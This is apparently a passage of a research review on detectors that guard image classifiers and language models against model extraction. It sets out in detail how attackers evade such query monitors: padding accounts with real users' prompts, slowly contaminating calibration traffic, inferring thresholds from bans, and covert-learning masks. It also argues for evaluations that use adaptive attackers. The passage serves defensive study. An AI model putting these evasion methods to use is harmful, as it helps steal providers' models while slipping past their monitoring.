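Attackers can often learn from the answers to cover queries when the target is an image classifier, so these queries are not pure overhead. The cover consists of natural images of the right kind, and training on such images improved Juuti and colleagues' surrogates far more than training on manufactured ones. On the clothing task, attackers who started from such images still had surrogates with about 75 per cent accuracy after VarDetect blocked them. Someone who diluted an attack with many such images might end up with a good surrogate even if the malicious queries contributed nothing.

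Among these image researchers, only Mei and colleagues measured this. They mixed ordinary images evenly into a Knockoff attack, then trained one surrogate on the whole stream and another on the ordinary images alone. The table gives each surrogate's accuracy, in per cent, for the largest supply of ordinary images they tried on each target.

| Target | Ordinary images | Whole stream, no defence | Whole stream, D-ADD | Ordinary images alone |
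|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 600 | 98.6 | 24.8 | 88.8 |
| Clothing | 600 | 76.2 | 18.6 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.3 | 25.9 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 61.7 | 9.4 | 36.6 |
| Flowers | 500 | 85.9 | 15.9 | 61.2 |

The defence counts as robust if the whole stream beats the ordinary images without D-ADD but does worse than them with it. D-ADD met this criterion in every case. The criterion is better than a detection rate because it measures whether the attack was worth the effort.

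The fall from 89.3 to 25.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 still exaggerates the protection. If a surrogate trained on all the answers reached only 25.9 per cent accuracy, an attacker with 5,000 ordinary images would discard the borrowed photographs, label the 5,000 images some other way and reach about 70.8 per cent. D-ADD would then have reduced the surrogate's accuracy by 18.5 points rather than 63. The attacker would probably also notice that the detector had reacted, because people who know what their ordinary images show can see when the answers to them are random.

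The test of ADD was also much milder than those of VarDetect and HODA. Ordinary images made up at most 10 per cent of the stream, and at most 1 per cent for digits and clothing. VarDetect's attackers used up to 95 per cent and HODA's up to 90. Mei and colleagues capped the share because they assumed that attackers have little ordinary data, and partly so that the mixed stream would beat the ordinary images alone when there was no defence, which is half of their criterion for success. ADD's performance at 50 or 90 per cent is unknown.

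They argue that a small window limits this kind of attacker. Suppose the attacker has H ordinary images, and a window passes when a share x of it looks ordinary. If the window holds N queries, the number that get through is about

H × (the smaller of N and 1/x).

ADD still worked when 10 per cent of the queries were ordinary, so an attacker presumably needs a larger share than that to evade it. More than one query in ten would then be ordinary, so shrinking ADD's windows from 64 or 256 queries would make no difference until they held fewer than ten, which would leave ADD very little to measure. The attacker is limited instead by the supply of ordinary images. If half the queries had to be ordinary, 5,000 such images would let 10,000 queries through in total.

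### Attacks aimed at the score

An attacker can also lower the detector's score by choosing or altering the malicious queries themselves. Pal and colleagues let an attacker use VarDetect's own encoder to try to alter images so that they would pass as ordinary. The attack failed at all five step sizes they tried, with up to 5,000 steps each. This is weak evidence of robustness, because it shows only that one standard search method, from those starting points, did not find images that VarDetect accepts. Such images exist, since ordinary digits pass, and a different method might find them.

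Liu and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks against their MMD test. The target model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker favoured queries that resembled benign traffic. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Detected at 5% of traffic | Detected at 10% or more | Student accuracy | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0 | 100 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
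| Queries chosen with a penalty for a high MMD | 70.0 | 100 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Queries chosen near benign traffic | 78.0 | 100 | 67.1 | 70.9 |

Guessing would get about half the reviews right, so the first adaptive attacker gave up a third of the student's advantage over guessing to reduce detection by 14 percentage points. That reduction is uncertain. If each rate comes from 50 windows, as in the paper's main experiments, it is a difference of seven windows, which is less than two standard errors.

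An attacker has little reason to make this trade. Sending the original queries more slowly also weakens the MMD signal, because they make up a smaller share of each window, and the only drawback for the student is the extra time. The result shows that these two attacks were poor, and a better one might lose less accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe their adaptive test as "representative rather than exhaustive" and say that stronger attackers could search larger pools of queries or rephrase them.

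Khilar found a more effective attack of this type, in which the attacker arranged the mathematics prompts with the two-scale test in mind. On the development weeks, this cut weekly detection from 80 to 31 per cent without adding any queries. In another attack, five of the fifty accounts carried the most conspicuous prompts. The basic method of selecting accounts still raised the alarm but flagged only those five, so banning them would barely have slowed the campaign. Selecting accounts by cosine, which ignores how extreme each account is, still flagged 49 to 59 per cent of the other colluders on the later weeks.

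### Padded accounts in real chat traffic

Khilar also padded the campaign's accounts so that half of each account's queries were real users' prompts. The table gives the percentage of padded campaigns caught each week. The last three rows come from the 17 weeks of data not used to design the detectors.

| Population | Two-scale test | Accounts selected by cosine | Same, scoring up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
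| Development weeks | 21 | 44–48 | 36–42 |
| Held-back weeks, 64–252 accounts | 0 | 50–57 | 0 |
| Same, second encoder | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Held-back, whole weeks | 0 | 96 | 0 |

All three detectors caught at least 86 per cent of unpadded campaigns on the held-back weeks. Padding shrinks each account's departure from normal traffic without changing its direction, and the cosine depends only on direction. The version that scores up to 20 groups also uses cosines, but it needs a higher threshold because ordinary traffic gets 20 chances to produce a high score. Ordinary users were also more coordinated in the held-back weeks, and the campaign no longer stood out from the most distinctive of them.

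Only one of the three detectors kept catching a third or more of padded campaigns when the designs were frozen and the attack was repeated on new data, although the development results had suggested that two would. None of the image detectors has been through a comparable test.

Padding reduces how much a student learns from a fixed number of queries. Khilar trained the weaker student, SmolLM2-360M, on padded and unpadded campaigns of the same size. Padding reduced its gain from 7.5 to 3.9 points at 1,000 queries, from 10.4 to 7.6 at 3,000, and from 15.9 to 12.1 at 10,000. The student learned about as much from a padded campaign as from an unpadded one half its size, so the real users' prompts taught it nothing useful. An attacker who can send twice as many queries can make up the loss.

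Padding helps the attacker when it delays the alarm enough. On the development weeks, under the strict lifetime limit on false alarms, padding delayed the two-scale test's typical alarm from week three to week fifteen. The student's gain by the time of the alarm rose from 12.7 to 15.5 points, because having five times as long more than made up for the lower gain per query.

The cosine method reversed this result. Under the weekly rule on the held-back weeks, it typically caught padded campaigns in the first week, when the student had gained 5.6 points, compared with 8.8 points for the unpadded campaign. Khilar did not test the method under the strict lifetime rule and calls the detection delay under that rule the most important number left unmeasured.

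### Campaigns that evaded every detector

Khilar then looked for campaigns that none of the detectors could catch. In theory, the least detectable campaign with a given share of useful prompts uses prompts that real users have sent, and sends the useful ones more often. Khilar built such a campaign from WildChat prompts, half of them about mathematics. On the held-back weeks, the three main detectors caught it at most 4 per cent of the time. After 3,000 queries, the student gained 2.2 points, compared with 10.4 from the undisguised campaign.

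Users' mathematics questions may be poor training material for a school-maths benchmark. Khilar therefore had a language model rewrite benchmark-style problems in the manner of real users. Only 395 of 5,000 rewrites passed a classifier trained to tell them from real prompts. A campaign that resampled the rewrites to resemble users' prompts as closely as possible evaded every detector, and the student gained 4.4 points. That was 42 per cent of the undisguised campaign's gain, the highest share for any undetected campaign.

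The share might exceed 42 per cent if a better model wrote the prompts. The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, and people trying to copy a leading model have access to far more capable ones. After the resampling, the campaign was equivalent to only about 151 distinct prompts, so a better model could have supplied more variety as well as a closer imitation. The 42 per cent is also a rough estimate. On a test of 400 problems, 4.4 points is about 18 problems, with a standard error of around 1.4 points, so the true share could easily be 30 or 55 per cent.

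The loss also disappears when the student already has the skill. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 10.1 points from 900 padded queries and 8.6 from 900 unpadded ones, a difference well within the noise. An attacker who only needs to bring out an existing ability therefore loses nothing measurable by evading detection. Attackers who resell access to the target don't have to invent convincing prompts, because their customers supply them. Khilar did not simulate these relays and considers them the most important experiment still to be run.

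An ideal detector would leave the attacker much less. If a share p of ordinary queries is useful, and the detector knows which accounts to watch, an attacker who sends n queries can add only about

√[2p(1 − p)n ln(1/α)]

useful ones before the detector has enough evidence. With p at 1.48 per cent, α at 1 per cent and twelve weeks of 1,640 queries, that is 51 extra queries, on top of the 291 that ordinary users would send anyway. The campaign built from WildChat prompts sent about 820 mathematics queries every week and still escaped. The real detectors had to find the accounts first and also had to tolerate groups of ordinary users who behave alike, which probably explains most of the gap.

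### Contaminated calibration

A provider calibrates its detector on traffic it believes to be benign. If an attacker is already active, the detector learns to treat part of the attack as normal. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack queries to the benign reference pool, resetting the threshold, and measuring the percentage of windows flagged.

| Attack queries in reference pool | Clean windows | Windows with 5% attack | Windows with 10% attack | Pure attack windows |
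|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 | 100 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 | 100 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 | 100 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 | 100 |

This pattern follows from the definition of MMD. If attack queries make up a share r of the window and a share g of the reference pool, the true MMD² is (r − g)² times that of a pure attack measured against a clean pool. When 5 per cent of the pool is attack queries, a clean window is as far from it as a window with 5 per cent attack queries is from a clean pool, and the test flags it about as often. A window with 5 per cent attack queries has the same distribution as the contaminated pool and passes.

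In this experiment, the many false alarms would warn the provider that something was wrong. A live service might get no such warning. If the attacker steadily supplies 5 per cent of all traffic, every window contains 5 per cent attack queries, and the test raises no alarm until the attacker stops.

Khilar tested an attacker who exploits this by building up the campaign slowly over the eight weeks used for calibration. The table gives detection rates, in per cent, on the held-back weeks, after the campaign had reached full size.

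| Detector | Sudden start | Slow build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Two-scale test, threshold from the eight preceding weeks | 79 | 32 |
| Two-scale test, threshold from all earlier weeks | 80 | 2 |
| Accounts selected by cosine | 98 | 32 |
| Same, scoring up to 20 groups | 89 | 0 |

A longer history did not protect the two-scale test. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, its threshold sits near the top 1 per cent of past scores. In a history of 1,000 windows, about ten or eleven high-scoring contaminated windows are therefore enough to set the threshold, even if the rest are clean. Liu and colleagues' MMD test was less affected by 1 per cent contamination, at least when attackers sent 10 per cent of the traffic. Its threshold comes from comparing random batches of the pool, and a little contamination affects all the batches slightly.

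The slow build-up delays the attacker by only about a month, provided no alarm sounds during it. A campaign that grows steadily to 1,640 queries a week over eight weeks collects roughly 6,500 answers in that time, about half of what it would have collected at full size. According to Khilar's gain curve, those answers would already have improved the weaker student by about 14 points.

Freezing the reference traffic at an early date keeps a later attacker out of it, but ordinary traffic then drifts away from the reference. On the development weeks, a slow build-up cut the two-scale test's detection rate from 95 to 12 per cent. A frozen reference raised it to 44 per cent, but with false alarms in 5.2 per cent of windows instead of the intended 1 per cent. Khilar also tried to detect the build-up itself by tracking the growing gap between scores against a frozen reference and scores against a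 recent one. This method caught 3 per cent of such campaigns.

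## Does a test without adaptive attackers support a claim of protection?

To claim that a detector protects a model is to claim that attackers within a stated budget will not get a useful surrogate. Many evaluations test a detector only on attacks that researchers designed without it in mind. The argument that such a test cannot support the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim of protection covers every attack within the stated budget.
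2. The attackers who matter can change their queries in response to the detector.
3. A test on fixed attacks measures only queries that someone chose without regard to the detector.
4. The test therefore sets no limit on what the attackers who matter can obtain.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, calls robustness a "negative goal" because a defence works only if no attack gets past it. To be testable, a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For extraction, this means stating how good a surrogate has to be to count as useful, what the attacker knows about the detector, and how many queries, accounts and ordinary inputs the attacker has. A single successful attack refutes the claim, but only if it stays within these limits.

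Random testing is a poor way to check a claim of protection. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker will search for the failing input and then use it.

Let Q(a) be the quality of the surrogate that attack a produces while the detector is running. A claim of protection means that Q(a) stays below a useful level q for every attack within the budget. A test on k attacks gives the largest of Q(a₁), …, Q(aₖ), which cannot exceed the largest value over all attacks. The test therefore gives a lower bound on the quality attackers can achieve, but the claim requires an upper bound. If Pal and colleagues had tested VarDetect's blocking only with borrowed photographs, they would have missed the Jacobian-based attack, which left the attacker with a far more accurate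 copy of the clothing classifier.

The campaigns that providers reported in 2026 support the premise that attackers adapt, since some attackers replaced banned accounts within hours. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated published defences with attacks designed for each one, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Both groups broke or substantially weakened every defence they examined.

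That record is only indirect evidence about extraction detectors. Someone who wants a classifier to make a mistake needs just one input that works, while an extraction attacker has to get thousands of queries past the detector and still learn from the answers. But the extraction attacker may be able to use entirely ordinary inputs. The argument doesn't depend on the record, because it requires only that attackers can adapt.

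A paper may include adaptive attackers who do not adapt to the detector. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including the detectors PRADA, SEAT and the MMD test. Its two adaptive attackers paraphrase the target's answers, or translate them into French and back, before training a student. This may remove signals that some defences hide in the answers, but it does not change the queries. The three detectors monitor only queries, so for them these attackers are no different from fixed ones.

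Fixed tests are still worth running because they can refute a claim of protection. PRADA missed the T-RND attack on traffic signs at two thresholds, which was enough to show that attackers could evade it there. Carlini and colleagues describe resistance to non-adaptive attacks as "necessary but not sufficient".

### Many real attackers are careless

A provider has to deal with the attackers it actually faces, and some of them have made little effort to hide. Alibaba's software put the same instruction in every request, and Khilar notes that detectors can easily find a shared template. A detector that stops four careless campaigns in five could prevent large losses even if an expert could evade it. On this view, fixed attacks are the realistic test, and evaluations don't need to include attackers who have studied the detector.

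Catching careless attackers is a good reason to run a detector, but a test with fixed attacks is a poor measure of how well it catches them. The attacks in such tests come from research papers rather than records of careless campaigns. A provider could get a better estimate by replaying campaigns it had identified through other evidence, such as payment records.

Careless attackers may also seem more common than they are, because providers catch more of them. Suppose a provider faces equal numbers of careless and careful campaigns, and detects 90 per cent of the careless ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones. About 90 per cent of the campaigns it detects will be careless. Careful attackers may also become more common once the detector is in use, since attackers have little reason to disguise their queries until a provider starts banning accounts because of them.

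A careless attacker can also be hard to catch. A reseller that forwards its customers' requests, as Moonshot's relay did, may send ordinary queries without trying to disguise them. Khilar suspects that no monitor limited to queries could identify such a relay.

### The provider can keep the detector secret

An attacker can't download the provider's detector and practise against it. They see only answers, delays and bans, and may lose an account with each failed attempt. The provider can also change the detector without notice. A test in which the attacker knows everything may therefore greatly underestimate how well a real service is protected.

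Security researchers assume that attackers know how a defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by sending queries. Encryption keys meet both conditions. For a detector, a fresh random choice of which accounts to examine each day might meet them too. The general detection method would not, because a provider whose detector compares sentence embeddings can't quickly switch to another method when that one leaks.

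Keeping a fixed threshold secret gives little protection because an attacker can infer it from bans. Suppose an attacker can escape detection by adding enough ordinary queries, and wants to find the smallest share of ordinary queries that works, to the nearest percentage point. The attacker tries 50 per cent on one account, then 75 per cent on the next if the provider banned the first, or 25 per cent if it didn't. Halving the range each time finds the answer with about seven accounts. Random or delayed bans would make each trial less informative and force the attacker to repeat it, but the search would still be possible.

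Researchers have shown that this kind of feedback helps attackers. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that several detectors of similar queries, including the original one by Chen and colleagues, were highly vulnerable to attackers who adapted their search for adversarial examples. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) explains that these attackers used a detector's rejections to learn how to avoid it.

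A provider that relies on secrecy can still test its claim by giving testers the full design except the designated secret, then counting how many accounts they use up before they can reliably evade the detector. That number measures the protection the secret provides. A test on fixed attacks can't measure this, because those attackers never try to discover anything.

### Raising the attacker's costs is worthwhile

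No detector can stop an attacker with unlimited money, but a detector protects a model well enough if it makes copying the model more expensive than building one, even if every attacker can eventually evade it. Copying makes commercial sense only if it is cheaper, which is why Shafran and colleagues include cost in their definition of a successful extraction.

This objection is right about what providers need. But a claim about cost also requires a test with adaptive attackers, because attackers will look for the cheapest method that works. The factor by which a detector raises the cost is

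M = cost of the cheapest successful attack with the detector / cost of the cheapest without it.

Suppose a fixed attack costs $50 without the detector and $800 with it. An evaluation using only that attack would report a factor of 16. If another attack costs $60 without the detector but only $120 with it, attackers will switch to it, and the true factor is at most 2.4 ($120/$50). Testing only the attack that is cheapest without the detector will usually exaggerate M.

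The number of accounts an attacker needs can be exaggerated in the same way. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), SEAT can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. That figure is the attacker's worst case, but a claim about cost needs the smallest number of accounts that any attack requires, and the price of each account.

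*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes increasing an attacker's effort more directly, by making each client solve a computing puzzle before reading an answer. The puzzles get harder as the account's queries reveal more about the model. This can multiply an attacker's computing effort by up to 100 while at most doubling an ordinary user's. But because the difficulty is set separately for each account, an attacker might keep the puzzles easy by dividing the queries among many accounts. Testers would need to try this before claiming the factor of 100 for such an attacker.

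### No adaptive test is exhaustive

The best evidence for this objection comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who re-examined thirteen defences and got past all of them, generally with simpler attacks than the original testers had used. Nearly all of these defences had already passed tests with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that nobody can automate such attacks, because each defence needs its own. If passing an adaptive test gave so little assurance, there seems little point in demanding one. However many attacks a detector survives, a critic can always say that a better one may exist. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist for evaluations neither necessary nor sufficient.

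The reply is that incomplete tests can still differ greatly in how much they reveal. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a detector really protects the model, and let s be the chance that a detector that doesn't protect it passes anyway. If every protective detector passes, then the probability of protection after a pass is

p / [p + (1 − p)s].

Suppose p, the probability before testing that a detector is adequate, is 20 per cent, and that adequate detectors always pass. If 90 per cent of inadequate detectors also pass a fixed test, passing it raises the probability only to 22 per cent. Passing an adaptive test raises it to 50 per cent if a quarter of inadequate detectors pass, and to 83 per cent if only 5 per cent do. These rates are invented, but they show that a fixed test is weak evidence because inadequate detectors are likely to pass it, not because it leaves some attacks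 untried, which every test does.

The timing of the attack affects s. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the designers then repair the defence, they need a new attack on the repaired version, just as a model needs new test data after its developers have tuned it on the old data. The attacker's attitude also matters. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers who have spent months making a defence work to change their frame of mind and try as hard as they can to break it. They also recommend publishing the code and trained models so that outsiders can try.

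An attack may fail because it is weak rather than because the defence works. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest checking that an attack succeeds more often as its budget grows and that it always succeeds with few enough restrictions. To test a detector, testers could keep increasing the attacker's supply of ordinary inputs until the attacker escapes detection. The amount needed to escape is more informative than a set of detection rates near 100 per cent. Mei and colleagues did not find this amount for ADD because they stopped when a tenth of the queries were ordinary. Testers should also confirm that the attack produces a good surrogate with the detector switched off.

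Nasr and colleagues give attackers large amounts of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. An extraction test has to limit queries and accounts, because the claim being tested is about what attackers can do within a budget. But testers have no similar reason to limit the effort that goes into designing the attack, because an attacker does that work once and can reuse the result in every later campaign.

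Published results should also include unsuccessful attempts. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers usually present only the final attack, so readers can't learn how its designers found it or what else they tried. Khilar published 184 predictions made before the experiments, 74 of which failed. Such a record shows how thoroughly someone has searched, which readers need to know to estimate s.

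Tramèr and colleagues say that a convincing claim for the techniques behind the thirteen defences needs a strong adaptive test. They do not say that the techniques are worthless, and even a broken defence may contain a useful idea.

### Three claims and their evidence

Much of the disagreement disappears once an evaluation states which claim it is making.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
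|---|---|---|
| The detector catches these attacks on this traffic | Detection and false-alarm rates on new data from the same sources, at a threshold chosen in advance | Much worse rates on further data from those sources |
| The detector multiplies the attacker's cost by M | Prices for queries and accounts, the surrogate's quality, and a determined search for cheaper attacks | A successful attack that raises the cost by less |
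| The detector prevents a useful copy | A proof that covers every attack in the threat model | One successful attack within the threat model |

Fixed attacks are enough to support the first claim. Liu and colleagues make roughly this claim when they call their MMD test a strong empirical baseline. A provider can use such a result to choose between detectors, but not to predict how well a new attack will work.

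Pal and colleagues go further and say that VarDetect detects even adaptive attackers who know about it, but attackers of the clothing classifier escaped when 5 per cent of their queries were malicious. The claim would have been accurate if limited to the shares of malicious queries at which detection succeeded. Their threat model also leaves out some important attackers. It treats each user as a single account, and it counts users as attackers only if they send random, altered or unrelated images. Someone who copies a model using only unaltered images of the right kind therefore counts as benign, yet Juuti and colleagues made a close copy of their digit classifier with natural images alone.

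Defences with different purposes also need different measurements. The benchmark in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* gives no overall score because some defences recognise suspicious queries, while others make answers less useful for training.

A long record of failed attacks by capable outsiders would be useful evidence that a defence prevents extraction, but only a proof would settle the matter. *QUEEN* (2024), a defence that alters answers, shows what part of such a proof might look like. Its theorem sets a minimum error for attackers who try to reconstruct the original answers from the altered ones, whatever method they use, including methods not yet invented. The theorem does not directly limit the quality of the surrogate, because an attacker may learn a good deal from answers that remain partly wrong. A comparable theorem for a detector would have to show that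 an attacker cannot train a useful surrogate with any stream of queries that escapes the alarm.

### Campaigns that match ordinary use

The main theorems about detectors describe their limits. Khilar's bound, for example, limits the chance of detecting a campaign to α/π, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and π is the share of weeks in which some benign group behaves exactly like the campaign. If α is 1 per cent and π is 10 per cent, the chance of detection is at most 10 per cent, even with a better encoder or scoring method.

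Khilar compares the result to a principle of steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material. A hidden message is undetectable if the material carrying it has the same distribution as material without a message.

The bound applies to the whole period that a test covers, so a provider can avoid it by testing over a longer period if a campaign persists. If the group's appearances are independent from week to week, the probability that it is active in two particular successive weeks is only 1 per cent. For a test that covers both weeks and has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the bound rises to 100 per cent and no longer restricts detection. The attacker could restore the resemblance by operating only one week in ten, but would then obtain 90 per cent fewer answers.

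Waiting doesn't help if the benign group is always present. When a company runs the same job every week, π is 100 per cent over any period, so the limit stays at 1 per cent. The same would be true of a relay whose traffic exactly matched that of ordinary customers. Khilar, who calls query monitoring "a filter, not a wall", leaves open whether a relay could achieve this, because one that mixes several people's conversations in one account, or forwards only the more valuable requests, might still look different. Even a small difference would let the provider accumulate evidence over time.

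### Learning in full view of the monitor

An attacker doesn't always have to match ordinary traffic exactly, because it may be enough that no monitor with realistic computing power can tell the difference. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) describes a biologist whose experiments are visible to everyone in the laboratory. She wants to choose experiments that let her learn how a molecule behaves but reveal nothing useful to the onlookers.

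Their definition of covert learning has two requirements. First, the learner must, with high probability, find a model nearly as good as the best in a chosen class. Second, a program that has only random examples of the target's behaviour must be able to fake a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one. Such an observer therefore learns nothing from watching the learner that random examples would not have revealed.

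The method hides each useful query behind a random-looking mask. Suppose the target reads four bits and returns 1 if exactly one of the first and third bits is 1. An attacker could query 1000 to learn whether the first bit matters, but that query might look suspicious.

The attacker first sends two random inputs, 0110 and 1101, and receives the answer 1 to both. Writing a 1 wherever the two inputs differ and a 0 elsewhere gives the mask 1011. The target computes a parity, meaning whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, so its answer to the mask is 0 if its two earlier answers match and 1 if they differ. They match, so the answer is 0. The attacker then combines 1000 with the mask in the same way and sends the result, 0011, to which the target answers 1. Combining that answer with the mask's 0 gives 1 as the answer to 1000, so the attacker learns that the first bit matters without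 sending the revealing query, 1000.

A monitor could break this small example by trying every combination of earlier queries. The real method uses many random inputs and flips a few bits of each mask at random. To find the combination, the monitor would have to solve learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The attacker knows the combination, so it can recover useful answers as long as the flips are rare. Canetti and Karchmer extend the technique to decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests on its features. This extension needs the stronger assumption that LPN is hard even for programs allowed much more time, called subexponential time. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Quantum Learning*, later developed forms of covert learning for quantum data that don't rely on any problem being hard to solve.

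Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, uses covert learning to prove a limit on detectors. The theorem covers any efficient defence that analyses the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model. The result concerns models that can be computed by a decision tree of polynomial size, meaning that the tree's size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. If the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no such defence for these models can be both sound and complete, even in a basic sense of completeness. The attack works without knowledge of the detector, so keeping the detector secret would not help.

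These results depend on what benign clients send. Canetti and Karchmer's attacker sends queries that look like uniformly random inputs. For an image classifier, such inputs look like static, and the provider could block anyone who sent thousands of them. Karchmer extends the method to some inputs whose features vary independently, but only for models that depend on very few of those features. This extension doesn't cover images or text, because neighbouring pixels and successive words are far from independent. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for detectors, but it doesn't provide a way to copy an image classifier or a language model undetected.

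Karchmer also shows how a provider could obtain provable security. Roughly, the detector has to restrict clients to queries that are no more useful than random ordinary inputs, and the model has to be hard to learn from such inputs. Many practical models, including Juuti and colleagues' digit classifier, fail the second condition, so an attacker can learn them from ordinary inputs without masking any queries. Under any detector, a client who may send n ordinary inputs can train a surrogate at least as good as those n answers allow. To make that surrogate worse, the provider has to restrict the number of queries or change the answers, and both affect honest customers.

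For most real models, providers cannot yet calculate from theory how much an attacker could extract. Zhao and colleagues concluded in their 2025 survey that existing frameworks could not quantify this under different constraints.
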